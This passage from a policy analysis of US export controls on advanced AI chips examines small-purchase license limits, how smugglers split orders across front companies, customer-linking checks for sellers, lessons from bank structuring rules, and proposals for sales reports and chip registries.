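The software may not keep working after diversion, because a buyer who lied about the destination is unlikely to leave it installed, and a new owner may be able to wipe the machine. The condition would be much stronger if the restriction were built into the chip, or if the chip stopped working without regular contact with the seller. Monitoring by the seller would help in either case, because a chip that stops reporting is at least a reason to call the customer.

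### Licenses for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mainly to restrict remote access to chips, but it also changed the rules for hardware. Advanced chips now need a license to be sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand appear in the criminal cases of the past two years. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

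Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face penalties such as import restrictions and a lower standing in the American export control system. Morrison Foerster explains that license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 have returned to their earlier form. Some shipments already in transit have 30 days to arrive under the previous terms.

Companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore receive 50,000 chips in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian university has to apply for a license to receive eight chips.

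There no longer seems to be an exception for small quantities. In August 2026 the catalog entry for AI chips still listed LPP, along with exceptions for gaming cards and weaker chips, memory, trusted foreign companies and manufacturing. Only LPP gave each buyer a yearly allowance of computing power, and it is now gone. LVS never applied. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions no replacement and excludes only American buyers from the five-country requirement. The rule does set a limit of 12 million TPP for remote access, but that limit applies to how much computing a data center supplies to Chinese customers. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still add an exception for small purchases.

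Treating buyers differently by nationality makes sense for the largest ones. Microsoft, for example, is well known to be American and has a great deal to lose from a violation. Nationality is less informative for small buyers. If a front company like Janford Realtor in Florida opened a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, the subsidiary would have an American parent on paper. A seller would need to find out who really controlled it, and the profit on an eight-chip order doesn't pay for much investigation.

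There is effectively no upper limit outside the listed countries. A Japanese company without Chinese ownership, for example, can import any number of chips without a license, as long as they aren't for a forbidden user or purpose. Smugglers may respond to the November rule by moving their front companies to a country that isn't listed yet.

### What the limits allow in chips

Comparing the limits requires a TPP figure for the GB300. Nvidia rates each of its AI chips at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, counted in the same way as the H100's speed. Its TPP is therefore about 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 3.8 H100s. With 8-bit numbers the result would be only about 40,000, so the 4-bit figure counts. (Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two such chips. If the March draft meant modules, its limit was twice as high as the table shows.)

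| Limit | Status in December 2026 | In H100s | In GB300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVS, dollar value per order | In force, but not for AI chips | 0 | 0 |
| $2,500 filing exemption | In force, unless a license is required | 0 | 0 |
| LPP, 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year | Never enforced, removed November 2026 | about 1,700 | about 450 |
| March 2026 draft, about 1,000 GB300s | Withdrawn | about 3,800 | about 1,000 |
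| Five-country requirement, most buyers | In force since November 19, 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-country requirement, US-headquartered buyers | In force, with reports | no limit | no limit |

The March draft allowed more than twice as much TPP as LPP did, although it came from an administration that had called for tighter enforcement. This may be because the draft required monitoring and special software, which LPP did not.

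The comparison will look different in a few years because, as chips become more powerful, a limit set in TPP covers fewer chips, while a limit set in chips allows more total computing power. LPP's limit of 26.9 million TPP would have covered about 5,400 A100s, 1,700 H100s, 750 B200s or 450 GB300s. A limit of 1,000 chips would have allowed 5 million TPP with A100s, nearly 16 million with H100s and 60 million with GB300s.

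From the A100 in 2020 to the GB300 in 2025, TPP per chip doubled about every 17 months. If that continued for another five years, LPP's allowance would cover fewer than 40 chips, and ordinary small customers would need licenses. Under the March draft, a buyer of 1,000 chips would by then have the equivalent of about 46,000 H100s. This trend partly overstates the gains, because the GB300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers have used mainly to run models and less to train them.

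A fixed TPP limit is the safer mistake if nobody revises it, because it errs toward too many license applications rather than too many diverted chips, but it would still need revising. BIS noted in January 2025 that leading developers were increasing their computing power severalfold each year, so a given allowance represents a shrinking fraction of what the best models require. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let a developer train a stronger model on the same hardware. BIS could review the limit every year or define it as a percentage of the largest known training cluster, but a percentage would let the limit rise even when amounts of computing power that used to exceed it remained dangerous.

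### How many buyers it takes to fill a cluster

Suppose someone wants 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP, and buys through front companies that each stay just below the limit. Under LPP, each company could buy up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, so six companies would be enough. Three would be enough if each ordered in both December and January. Under the March draft, three companies could buy the same computing power by ordering a total of about 2,600 GB300s.

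To assemble a cluster of 10,000 GB300s, or 600 million TPP, the smuggler would need 23 companies in a single year under LPP, or 11 under the draft if each bought 999 chips. If the limit were one server with eight chips, the smuggler would need 1,250 companies.

Six front companies are not many. Prosecutors say that a single defendant in the Super Micro case placed orders through several companies he owned. Suppose each front has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, independently of the others. All six would escape notice about 74 percent of the time, all 23 would about 31 percent of the time, and all 1,250 would almost never. Real fronts are less independent than this because they share owners, bank accounts and shippers. If somebody investigates one front, they may find the rest, which makes using many fronts even riskier.

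Under LPP, the last step, assembling the cluster, would have been illegal without a license, because six companies in one country could not have used the exception to transfer their chips to a common owner. But the buyers in this example intend to break the law anyway. The ban on transfers does little to help prosecutors discover the cluster, although it gives them a charge to bring once they do.

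The documented cases suggest that LPP's limit was high for its purpose. Epoch AI estimates that ALX moved about 1,600 H100s in nearly three years, less than one buyer's allowance for a single year. Hao Global's 1,776 would have had to be spread over two years or two buyers. None of these chips could lawfully have gone to China under LPP, but a smuggler willing to lie about the destination could have kept each of the smaller known schemes under the limit with one or two plausible recipients. The cases of 2,000 to 10,000 chips averaged about 5,000, which would have required about three recipients.

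### The cost of low limits

Chip companies and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and according to Morrison Foerster this was the background to BIS's decision not to enforce it. The main argument against low limits is delay. The average license application took 62 days in 2025. Eight chips sitting idle for that long lose about 11,900 chip-hours, worth some $24,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That is around a tenth of the price of a server in the Zheng case, about $227,000. Large buyers can plan for the delay and already employ export lawyers, but a start-up or university department may have a grant that expires and no one on staff who has applied for a license before.

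Low limits also leave officials less time to examine large cases like Megaspeed, because they have to review small purchases such as university servers. If 5,000 foreign customers a year each bought one server, a license requirement would add about a sixth to BIS's caseload. Those applications would cover 40,000 chips in total, fewer than the 50,000 in the disputed gap at Megaspeed.

Competition also matters, because a customer who can't get one American server quickly may buy a Chinese one and learn to write software for it. BIS partly accepted this reasoning in 2025, when it argued that the United States needed to stay ahead in the global AI industry and that the world would not get the full benefits of AI unless trusted buyers abroad could obtain chips in large quantities.

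Supporters of low limits can reply that 62 days is an average across all controlled products. BIS could decide simple applications from known universities in a few days if Congress gave it the staff. Supporters can add that the burden falls on a small part of the market, because most computing power goes to large buyers who would need a license under any plausible limit. The loss of customers to Chinese suppliers is harder to judge, since it depends on whether those suppliers have chips to spare for export. Losing a single server sale also matters much less than losing a national data center.

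Supporters argue more convincingly that a generous exemption would make small sales the obvious route for smugglers once BIS examines large orders more strictly.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about sales of different sizes. The objections about delay and paperwork are convincing for one or a few servers, but much weaker for 1,700 H100s, which cost tens of millions of dollars. A buyer with that much to spend can pay for a lawyer and wait two months. A limit of 64 H100-equivalents, or eight servers, would exempt most university departments and small companies, while a smuggler would need 157 front companies to assemble a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

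Today's rules in the five countries are stricter than that for everyone except American companies, and officials probably spend a good deal of time on harmless buyers as a result. BIS could replace the license for small purchases with a short notice before shipment, as it already does for some gaming cards. A notice takes the seller perhaps an hour and doesn't delay the customer for two months. It also gives BIS a name, an address and a number of chips, which it needs to recognize a buyer who returns under another name.

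## Identifying hardware buyers and adding up their purchases

A size limit restrains a buyer only if someone adds up everything that buyer receives, including through front companies. Registering a company costs a few hundred dollars in many countries, while a server costs more than $200,000, so setting up more front companies adds almost nothing to a smuggler's costs.

No American rule currently makes sellers add up each buyer's AI chip purchases, since none gives each buyer an allowance. Existing rules do push sellers to find out who their buyers are and who owns them. A new exemption for small sales would need that information too, and would need someone to add up each buyer's purchases.

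### From a customer's name to a running total

The work has five steps:

1. The seller records the customer's legal name, registration number, address and business, where the chips will go, and who is paying.
2. The seller finds the customer's owners and its ultimate parent.
3. Someone links customers that appear to be related because they share directors, addresses, payers or shippers.
4. For each linked group, someone converts the orders of the past twelve months into total processing performance (TPP) and adds them up.
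5. If the next order would take the total past the limit, the seller holds it and asks for an explanation or applies for a license.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that chip sellers collect most of the details in the first step. The customer should state whether it will use the chips, keep them in stock, rent them out or resell them, and, if it will resell them, to whom. New customers should supply a copy of their business license. The list surprisingly leaves out the account that pays for the order, even though payments from Hong Kong and mainland China were among the clearest signs against ALX Solutions.

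Linking customers is the hardest step because the clues vary in strength. Two companies with the same director are probably related, but two that use the same shipping company may not be, since a large shipper has thousands of clients. A shared payer is usually good evidence, because someone has to pay for each server and a smuggler has fewer bank accounts than company names. If one company shares a director with a second, and the second shares a payer with a third, all three belong in one group, even though the first and third have no direct link.

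### The ban on splitting orders

Section 740.3, the exception for low-value goods, bans splitting orders. The ban doesn't cover AI chips, but anyone drafting a limit for chips would probably start from it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule forbids exporters to split an order above the dollar limit into two or more orders, or to spread it over several shipments to make it look smaller. Exporters and buyers also may not "structure or adjust" orders to fit the limit, alone or together. An exporter may still use several boxes for an order that is truly below the limit. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on why somebody divided an order, which is difficult to prove from invoices alone.

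The yearly cap of twelve times the order limit needs no proof of motive. It applies to middlemen as well as final recipients, so a single shipper can't collect unlimited amounts for many small buyers.

However, the cap applies to "the same" recipient, and the section doesn't mention companies with a common owner, so three subsidiaries of one group would seem to get three caps. If the group created them to get the extra caps, it would break the ban on structuring, but an exporter who dealt with only one of them would have no way to tell. An exporter also can't count what other exporters have shipped to the same customer.

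### Finding the ultimate parent

Ownership matters even for an order of a single AI chip. A company anywhere in the world needs a license to receive one if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This requirement dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it to another part of the regulations for the more powerful chips, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it had not. Genuine data center operators that already had such chips and otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing them until further notice.

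The guidance sets no ownership percentage at which one company becomes another's parent. It also concerns parent companies, and a front company may not have one. If an individual in Singapore owns a company there on paper but secretly acts for a buyer in Shenzhen, the company's headquarters and recorded owner are both in Singapore. The law firm Crowell & Moring sensibly advises exporters to look for the ultimate beneficial owners, the people who own or control a customer in the end. But a paid stand-in will also appear to be the beneficial owner unless the seller checks who supplied the money.

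BIS has a second ownership test, which it has suspended. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a license for some or all American goods, and *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended these restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule added together the shares of different listed owners, so two with 25 percent each would be enough. BIS suspended it in November 2025 for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. For AI chips, the parent test still covers many of the companies affected by the suspension, because it applies to the foreign subsidiaries of every Chinese company, listed or not. It may miss a joint venture in which several listed companies each hold a minority share, and it doesn't cover the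 subsidiaries of a listed company that is itself based in, say, the United Arab Emirates.

Once a seller knows the ultimate parent, it can add up purchases by counting all companies under that parent as one buyer. This works well for honest corporate groups, which publish their structure. For front companies, the seller has to rely on the weaker clues in addresses and payments.

### When ignoring a warning sign counts as knowledge

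Many duties under the EAR depend on what the seller knows. The regulations' definition of "knowledge", quoted by the law firm MassPoint PLLC, also includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is so. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A distributor who strongly suspects that a customer will ship the servers to China, and sells anyway, may count as knowing it.

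Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller may accept what the customer states without verifying it, provided nothing about the order is unusual and no specific rule requires more. If there is a warning sign, or "red flag", the seller must ask questions. The sale may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. If they don't and the seller ships anyway, the seller risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation. A seller who remains worried should refuse the order or send the facts to BIS, for instance in a license application.

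Sellers can't protect themselves by staying ignorant. Telling sales staff not to discuss where the chips will end up is "self-blinding", which BIS usually treats as making a violation worse. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge. If a customer mentions Shenzhen to a salesperson, the company may be liable even if its compliance office never heard about it.

This standard covers some order splitting. A distributor would have trouble claiming ignorance if its own invoices showed one Hong Kong account paying for three supposedly unrelated customers. But if the second and third customers bought elsewhere, the distributor would have no evidence of a link to disregard.

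The Entity List's requirements apply whether or not the exporter knew of the restriction, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* (2025). Even a seller of one chip therefore has good reason to screen customers' names against the list, and software makes this quick.

### Warning signs for chip sales

The supplement's general warning signs go back to 1996 and include a buyer who offers to pay cash for a very expensive item and a freight company listed as the final destination. In May 2025, BIS added eleven more signs for advanced chips. The table lists these eleven in shortened form, with an estimate of how useful each is to a distributor selling a single eight-chip server.

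| Warning sign | Use to a seller of eight chips |
|---|---|
| Customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Easy to ask, but true of most new customers |
| Customer's purchases rose sharply after October 2022 | Seller sees only its own sales |
| Home address and no other site, for more chips than one person would use | Easy to check |
| Almost no presence online, or suspicious differences between language versions of its website | Easy to check |
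| Installation address unknown, or location of headquarters or ultimate parent unclear | Easy to ask, hard to verify |
| Recipient is a shipper, mail center or other business with no need for many chips | Easy to check |
| Address matches or resembles that of a restricted party | Easy with screening software |
| End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Usually easy to check |
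| Buyer is in a country that requires a license | Easy to check |
| Data center can't confirm enough power, cooling or space | Little use, since one server needs so little |
| Buyer rents out computing and can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China | Seller can get a statement but can't verify it |

The two warning signs about October 2022, when the controls began, have limited value because many AI companies were founded later and most of the older ones have bought far more chips since. The sign about unclear headquarters affects sellers more. A seller normally needs to investigate only after something looks wrong, but under this sign, not knowing who owns the customer is itself a warning, so in practice every chip seller has to ask about ownership.

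None of the eleven signs involves comparing one ordinary customer with another. A seller should notice if a customer's address resembles that of a restricted company, and a sign in the older supplement covers a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List. Neither document lists a warehouse shared by two unlisted companies as suspicious. BIS wrote these signs to find forbidden buyers, and it would need to add others to find split orders.

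The May 2025 guidance also recommends checks on new customers, especially those outside a group of close US allies. Sellers should look up when the company was founded, ask what it will do with the chips, and get a signed certificate about the end user and end use. The data center should confirm in writing that the user may operate there, and BIS considers it good practice to visit the site or send an independent auditor. Data centers able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced chips deserve extra attention. At ten kilowatts per server, that is about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 H100s.

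A distributor selling eight chips could do perhaps half of these checks. If a server costs $227,000 and the distributor keeps 5 percent, the sale earns about $11,000. That is enough to pay someone for an afternoon to screen names, look up the company in a public register, read its website, call its listed number and compare the payer with the buyer. The distributor can also ask for the certificate and the business license. An auditor's visit abroad would use up much of the profit, and tracing owners through several countries could cost more than the sale earns. The distributor could spread such costs over a regular customer's orders, but a smuggler who splits purchases among distributors doesn't become a regular customer of any of them.

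### Customer checks for H200 sales to China

The January 2026 rule on the H200 and similar chips has much heavier requirements. Exporters who want case-by-case review for a sale to China or Macau have to satisfy a list of conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and several concern the customer's own customers:

- The recipient must describe how it screens people who want to use the chips remotely, and the exporter passes this to BIS.
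- The exporter must list every intended remote user that is located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or has its ultimate parent there.
- A recipient that rents out the chips must keep military and other barred users away from them. It also may not pass models trained on them to anyone the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- The exporter must describe the physical security of the recipient's site.

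An independent American laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. Testing helps prevent the wrong product from being shipped, but it provides no information about the buyer.

The rule makes no exception for small orders, so a Chinese university that wants eight H200s faces the same requirements as a cloud company that wants 8,000. A small distributor could hardly apply without the manufacturer's help, because the application has to state how many of the chips have shipped to customers in the United States and show that the sale won't take factory capacity from American buyers. A reseller doesn't have the figures for this, though Nvidia does. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total,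 or 17 minutes per application, which is hardly enough time to collect a list of remote users.

A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s shipped from the United States to Beijing, but because of the parent test, BIS starts from a presumption of denial if the company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia. There is some logic to this difference, because BIS can require a named site and a list of users for the direct sale, but the stricter treatment gives the subsidiary a reason to hide its parent.

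### What bank reporting can and cannot teach

Banks have dealt with split transactions for half a century. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the Treasury's regulations, an American bank must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. If the bank knows that several cash deposits on one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together, even if they were made at different branches, so two deposits of $6,000 require a report. The law also makes it a crime to divide transactions to avoid the report, known as structuring, even if the money came from an honest business.

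*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) shows how this works when the customer uses several institutions. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000. To pay the debt, he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank, so no bank had a transaction large enough to report. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year.

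A separate offense of structuring would work well for chips. The EAR ban transactions intended to evade the regulations, but with a specific offense, prosecutors could charge a buyer for splitting orders to stay below a limit without having to prove that the chips were going to China. Often they can't prove that until the chips have gone. The cash report is also a good model because it gives investigators a record without delaying the customer's transaction.

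Banks must also report transactions they find suspicious, including suspected structuring, and this requirement may be the most useful one to copy. BIS lets a seller with doubts turn down an order without reporting it. The buyer can then try another distributor, who doesn't know about the refusal. If sellers had to report refusals, BIS could warn other sellers or look for the buyer's name in later export records. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) suggested adapting bank rules along these lines, mainly for customers of cloud providers.

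The one-day period for adding up purchases would be useless for chips, which a buyer can stockpile over months. Resale is a bigger difference between chips and cash. Criminals usually have to bring large amounts of cash back to a bank before they can buy a house with it, which gives the bank another chance to notice. A smuggled chip can be resold and used without ever returning to an authorized seller.

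Sellers also know less about their customers than banks do. A bank checks each customer's identity when it opens an account and keeps a history of payments, while a distributor may deal with a buyer only once. Neither can see what the customer does at a competitor. The Treasury collects reports from all banks in one database, but that didn't help with Ratzlaf's checks, because transactions below the limit normally produce no report. A chip rule that required reports only above a limit would have the same weakness. A better rule would require a report for every sale of an advanced chip, however small. That is practical for chips, though not for cash, because a year's chip sales number in the millions of units, mostly in large orders.

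Banks could help identify chip buyers directly, since they see who pays. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised them to weigh heavily whether a customer appears on its restricted lists. MassPoint PLLC adds that banks may not rely on a customer's assurances about exports when they have reason to know the assurances are false. A bank that handled an electronics exporter's account could notice that payers and recipients didn't match, as at ALX.

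### An invented example with three companies and two distributors

Suppose a rule lets each buyer receive up to 64 H100-equivalents in any twelve months without a license. One person secretly controls three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, in a country where ordinary buyers need no license. Two distributors, North and South, sell them 14 servers with eight H100s each.

| Month | Company | Distributor | H100s | Delivered to | Paid by |
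|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Alder | North | 32 | Harbor warehouse | Dogwood Trading |
| March | Birch | South | 40 | Harbor warehouse | Birch |
| May | Alder | South | 16 | Harbor warehouse | Alder |
| August | Cedar | North | 24 | Hill Street office | Dogwood Trading |

North sells 32 chips to Alder and 24 to Cedar. If its staff are careful, they notice that Dogwood Trading paid for both companies' chips and treat the two as one buyer. The total is 56, still under the limit. South's staff may notice that Birch and Alder use the same warehouse and add their purchases of 40 and 16 chips, which also total 56. Both distributors have identified their customers, linked them correctly and added up their purchases, but neither has a reason to stop a sale.

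Finding the real total of 112 chips requires both sales lists and the links between the companies. Sorted by company name, the combined lists show 48 chips for Alder, 40 for Birch and 24 for Cedar, all below 64. Birch and Cedar have no warehouse, payer or distributor in common, so they can be grouped only because each has a link to Alder.

The timing of the record matters too. If South had been able to check a shared record in March, it would have seen that 32 chips had gone to the same warehouse in January. Birch's 40 would have brought the total to 72, and South would have put the second of the four orders on hold. If the distributors reported their sales only at the end of the year, officials would discover the group after all 112 chips had arrived and possibly been moved elsewhere.

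Distributors are reluctant to show competitors their customer lists, so BIS or a neutral company would probably have to own any shared record. The owner would only warn a distributor when a group's total purchases were too high, without revealing who had sold the other chips.

### New companies, used chips and false matches

A more careful buyer than the one in the example could give each company its own warehouse, bank account and paid director. Schneider and colleagues cite interviews in which American officials estimated that the Russian and Chinese militaries need "mere days" to set up a shell company for buying controlled technology, while finding the smuggling can take years. A company founded last week has no tax filings or former directors, so there is little to link it to the buyer's other companies.

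In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends that exporters use specialized software to search corporate filings for hidden connections to restricted companies. The software can follow chains of ownership that a clerk would miss, and it costs less than an investigator. Avellar describes it as a way to screen buyers before export that can't monitor them afterwards. Its results also depend on what the filings contain, and some countries don't publish the names of companies' owners at all.

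For a new company, a smaller allowance may work better than a deeper search. If companies in their first year could buy only one server without a license, instead of eight, a smuggler relying on new companies would need eight times as many of them. The lower limit would also cause some delay for honest start-ups. A smuggler could get around both this limit and BIS's advice to check the date of incorporation by buying an old, inactive company, so sellers would also need to ask about recent changes of ownership.

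When used chips are resold without a record, the original buyer's total stays too high and the new owner's too low. A university that sells its old servers should get that part of its allowance back, and the servers should count toward the new owner's total. Schneider and colleagues proposed that sellers register each chip's unique identifier with BIS and report second-hand sales as well as chips lost or destroyed. BIS's May 2025 guidance relies on contracts in which the first buyer promises to follow the EAR and to impose the same duty on the next one. This costs little but leaves officials without a record. Under any system, a buyer that resells chips should get its allowance back only after the new owner has confirmed the purchase. Otherwise it could reset its total to zero by reporting an invented sale.

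Linking customers will also connect some who are unrelated. The Harbor warehouse might be a logistics center with 200 tenants, and Dogwood Trading might be a leasing company that finances servers for many unrelated businesses. A match on a common name like Wei Zhang is weak evidence without a matching date of birth. Suppose that 5,000 companies make small purchases in a year and 50 of them are fronts. A system that flags 80 percent of the fronts and only 2 percent of the honest companies would flag 40 fronts and 99 honest companies, so about seven in ten flagged companies would be honest.

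The usual remedy is to ask before refusing, and BIS's supplement already lets a seller go ahead once a warning sign has a good explanation. The logistics center can confirm how many tenants it has, and the leasing company can produce its contracts. Requiring two separate links before flagging anyone would remove many false matches, but it would also have cleared Alder, Birch and Cedar, since each pair shared at most one thing. A single link could therefore prompt a phone call, and two could justify holding the order until the customer answers.

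Some correctly matched purchases are harmless. A large university may have 30 departments that each buy a server for their own research. Together they would receive 240 chips, almost four times the limit in the example, without anyone having split an order. A one-year license for the whole university would solve this if someone there keeps track of where the servers are.

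## Sales reports, chip registries and trade statistics

Adding up a buyer's purchases across many sellers requires a common record, which BIS could build by combining several reports it already receives. None of these reports covers every AI chip sale, but an official can use them to search thousands of sales in the time it would take to investigate one.

### Reports that exporters already file

The largest record is the electronic declaration that American exporters file in the government's Automated Export System. It lists the exporter, the ultimate consignee and any party in between. It also gives the destination, quantity, value, tariff classification, control list number and a code for the license or license exception. The exporter must state whether the consignee is a direct user, a government body or a reseller. The government receives the declaration two hours before departure for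 air cargo and 24 hours before loading for sea cargo.

An analyst could take a year of these filings, keep the ones with the control number for AI chips, and list every consignee that bought from three or more exporters. Converting the results to total processing performance (TPP) would be slower because the quantity may count servers instead of chips. A server with eight H100s and one with eight far more powerful chips can both appear as one unit. The filing also leaves out serial numbers and the party that paid, and the payer was the telling clue at ALX Solutions.

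License Exception NAC, which covers gaming cards and weaker data center chips bound for China and other arms-embargoed countries, produces a more detailed record. The exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance*, the notice gives the chip's TPP, the parties to the sale, and the volume and value of the shipment. A data sheet shows how the maker designed and marketed the chip. One notice can cover many shipments of the same item to the same end user if their total quantity and value stay within the stated amounts. This works well for small lots because the exporter commits to a total at the start and BIS doesn't have to add up the deliveries. But the total covers only one exporter's sales. Under the companion exception, ACA, exporters send no notice, so BIS has only the code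 in the export filing.

A third BIS report covers high-performance computers. Under section 743.2 of the EAR, anyone who exports one to certain countries must report the shipment by the end of the following month. The report lists the end user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number, and the model and serial number of each machine. An inspector who finds a server in the wrong building can use its serial number to trace it to the exporter, however small the order was.

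This report probably doesn't cover the newest AI servers. It applies only above a set speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but AI developers hardly use. Nvidia has removed most of the 64-bit hardware from its latest AI chips. A GB300 performs about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 34 trillion for the older H100. The report's list of countries dates from the 1990s and includes China and Vietnam but not Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

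| Record | When the exporter files it | Serial numbers | Main gap for small lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export filing | Before departure | No | Shipments between foreign countries |
| NAC notice | At least 25 days before shipping | No | Covers only gaming cards and weaker chips |
| Section 743.2 report | By the end of the following month | Yes | Old speed measure and old country list |

The rule of November 19, 2026, added another reporting requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts American-owned buyers in Malaysia and the four other high-risk countries from the license requirement only if the delivery is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must report it. Foreign distributors must therefore report too, which will give BIS a record of shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia that American export filings miss. Other buyers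 in the five countries need a license, and the applications also give BIS a record. BIS should now learn of nearly every lawful delivery of advanced chips to these countries, even one of only eight chips.

How much the new reports help with small lots depends on whether they identify individual chips. If BIS knows only that an American cloud company received 800 chips in Malaysia, it can't tell whether eight that turn up in Shenzhen are among them. The reports also cover only the five countries. A distributor in Taiwan can sell a server to a Japanese company without filing anything in Washington, and nobody will report it if the server later moves illegally to Malaysia.

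The information also has to reach someone who can act on it. In March 2025 the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in December 2026 that his officials were struggling to enforce the American rules because they had no proper records of the chip customers. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he asked Washington for the importers' names. He told parliament that Malaysia needed them to stop illegal re-exports to China, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The request seems reasonable, since Malaysia has customs officers at the port but Nvidia and the server makers hold the best customer lists. Washington may worry that a leaked list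 would warn smugglers, but it could begin by sharing the names of small, recently founded importers, which Malaysian officials are least likely to know.

### A registry of individual chips

Export filings and notices record sales, while a chip registry would record each chip's identifier, current owner and location. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed one in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), after finding that BIS had no reliable way to know where exported chips were supposed to be.

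In a chip registry, the manufacturer would give each chip a unique identifier, and the exporter would register it under the first buyer's name. BIS would collect this data through a license that it would normally grant, on condition that the holder reports, much as exporters do under section 743.2. After registration, the owner would have to report reselling, losing or destroying the chip. BIS could choose chips from the registry at random and ask their owners to present them.

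The database would cost little. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and a full program about $11 million a year. Staff account for $9.9 million of that annual cost, and 30 of the 33 employees would work in field offices that inspect chips.

CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer from inspection as long as they remain a small part of the market. This makes sense if small buyers still have to register, because BIS could then see whether the exempt segment was growing and end the exemption if it was. Without registration, BIS would find out about the growth only after the chips had gone.

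Any chip registry is open to false reports, because an owner could sell a chip and report it broken. Fist and Grunewald estimated from the manufacturer's specifications and older failure data that about 5 percent of A100s fail each year in heavy use. At that rate, owners of 10 million registered chips would report about half a million failures a year. An owner of 1,000 chips should expect about 50 failures, so reporting 60 would not look suspicious. An owner of eight has about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure in a year but less than a 6 percent chance of two or more. A small owner could therefore sell one chip and report it broken without attracting attention, but could not do the same with a whole server.

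If a smuggler controlled 125 front companies with eight chips each and reported one failure at every company, the total would be 125 failures, when 50 would be normal. BIS could notice the excess only if it had already linked the companies. It would be simpler to require owners to send dead chips to the manufacturer or a licensed recycler, which would confirm each chip's identifier.

### Small owners, secrecy and chips already abroad

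For a university with one server, registering would take a few minutes, and the distributor could do it at the time of sale. Remembering to update the entry five years later is harder. By then the laboratory may have closed, the staff may have left, or an auction house may have sold the equipment in bulk. Suppose 25,000 small owners have registered and 2 percent of them forget to report a move or sale each year. BIS would then have 500 discrepancies a year to look into, nearly all of them innocent. That is more than a quarter of the number of end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025. A yearly email asking owners to confirm their entries would probably prevent many of these cases at almost no cost.

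The registry would also be valuable to spies and thieves because it would show how much computing power each company and research institute owned and where it kept the machines. BIS may not be the best custodian because its computer systems are aging. Each manufacturer could instead keep the records for its own chips and answer BIS's questions about particular identifiers or buyers. This would put less information in one place, but it would be harder for BIS to add up purchases by someone who buys several brands.

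Members of Congress have taken up part of the idea. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is mainly about checking where chips are. It would also allow, but not oblige, the Commerce Secretary to keep a registry of each covered chip's location and current end user, and to require license holders to supply the information.

A registry works only if its entries can be reliably matched to physical chips. Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told the House science committee that a December 2024 investigation by The Information had found smugglers faking this match. When they expected an inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did much the same a year later. The identifier therefore has to be inside the chip, where an inspector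 can read it electronically. Fist and Grunewald budgeted for a plug-in scanner to do this.

Chips that have already been resold abroad are harder to register. American law still applies to them, but an owner in Shenzhen is very unlikely to register, and an owner in Dubai who bought from a reseller may not know that the registry exists. BIS could start with the manufacturers' lists of every chip they have made and ask the first buyers to account for theirs. If a buyer said it had sold its chips, BIS could ask the next owner. The process would stop at any owner who refused to answer or could not be found, but knowing where it stopped would be useful. After a year, BIS could list the unclaimed chips as suspect, though many of them would have been scrapped.

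### Finding missing chips in trade statistics

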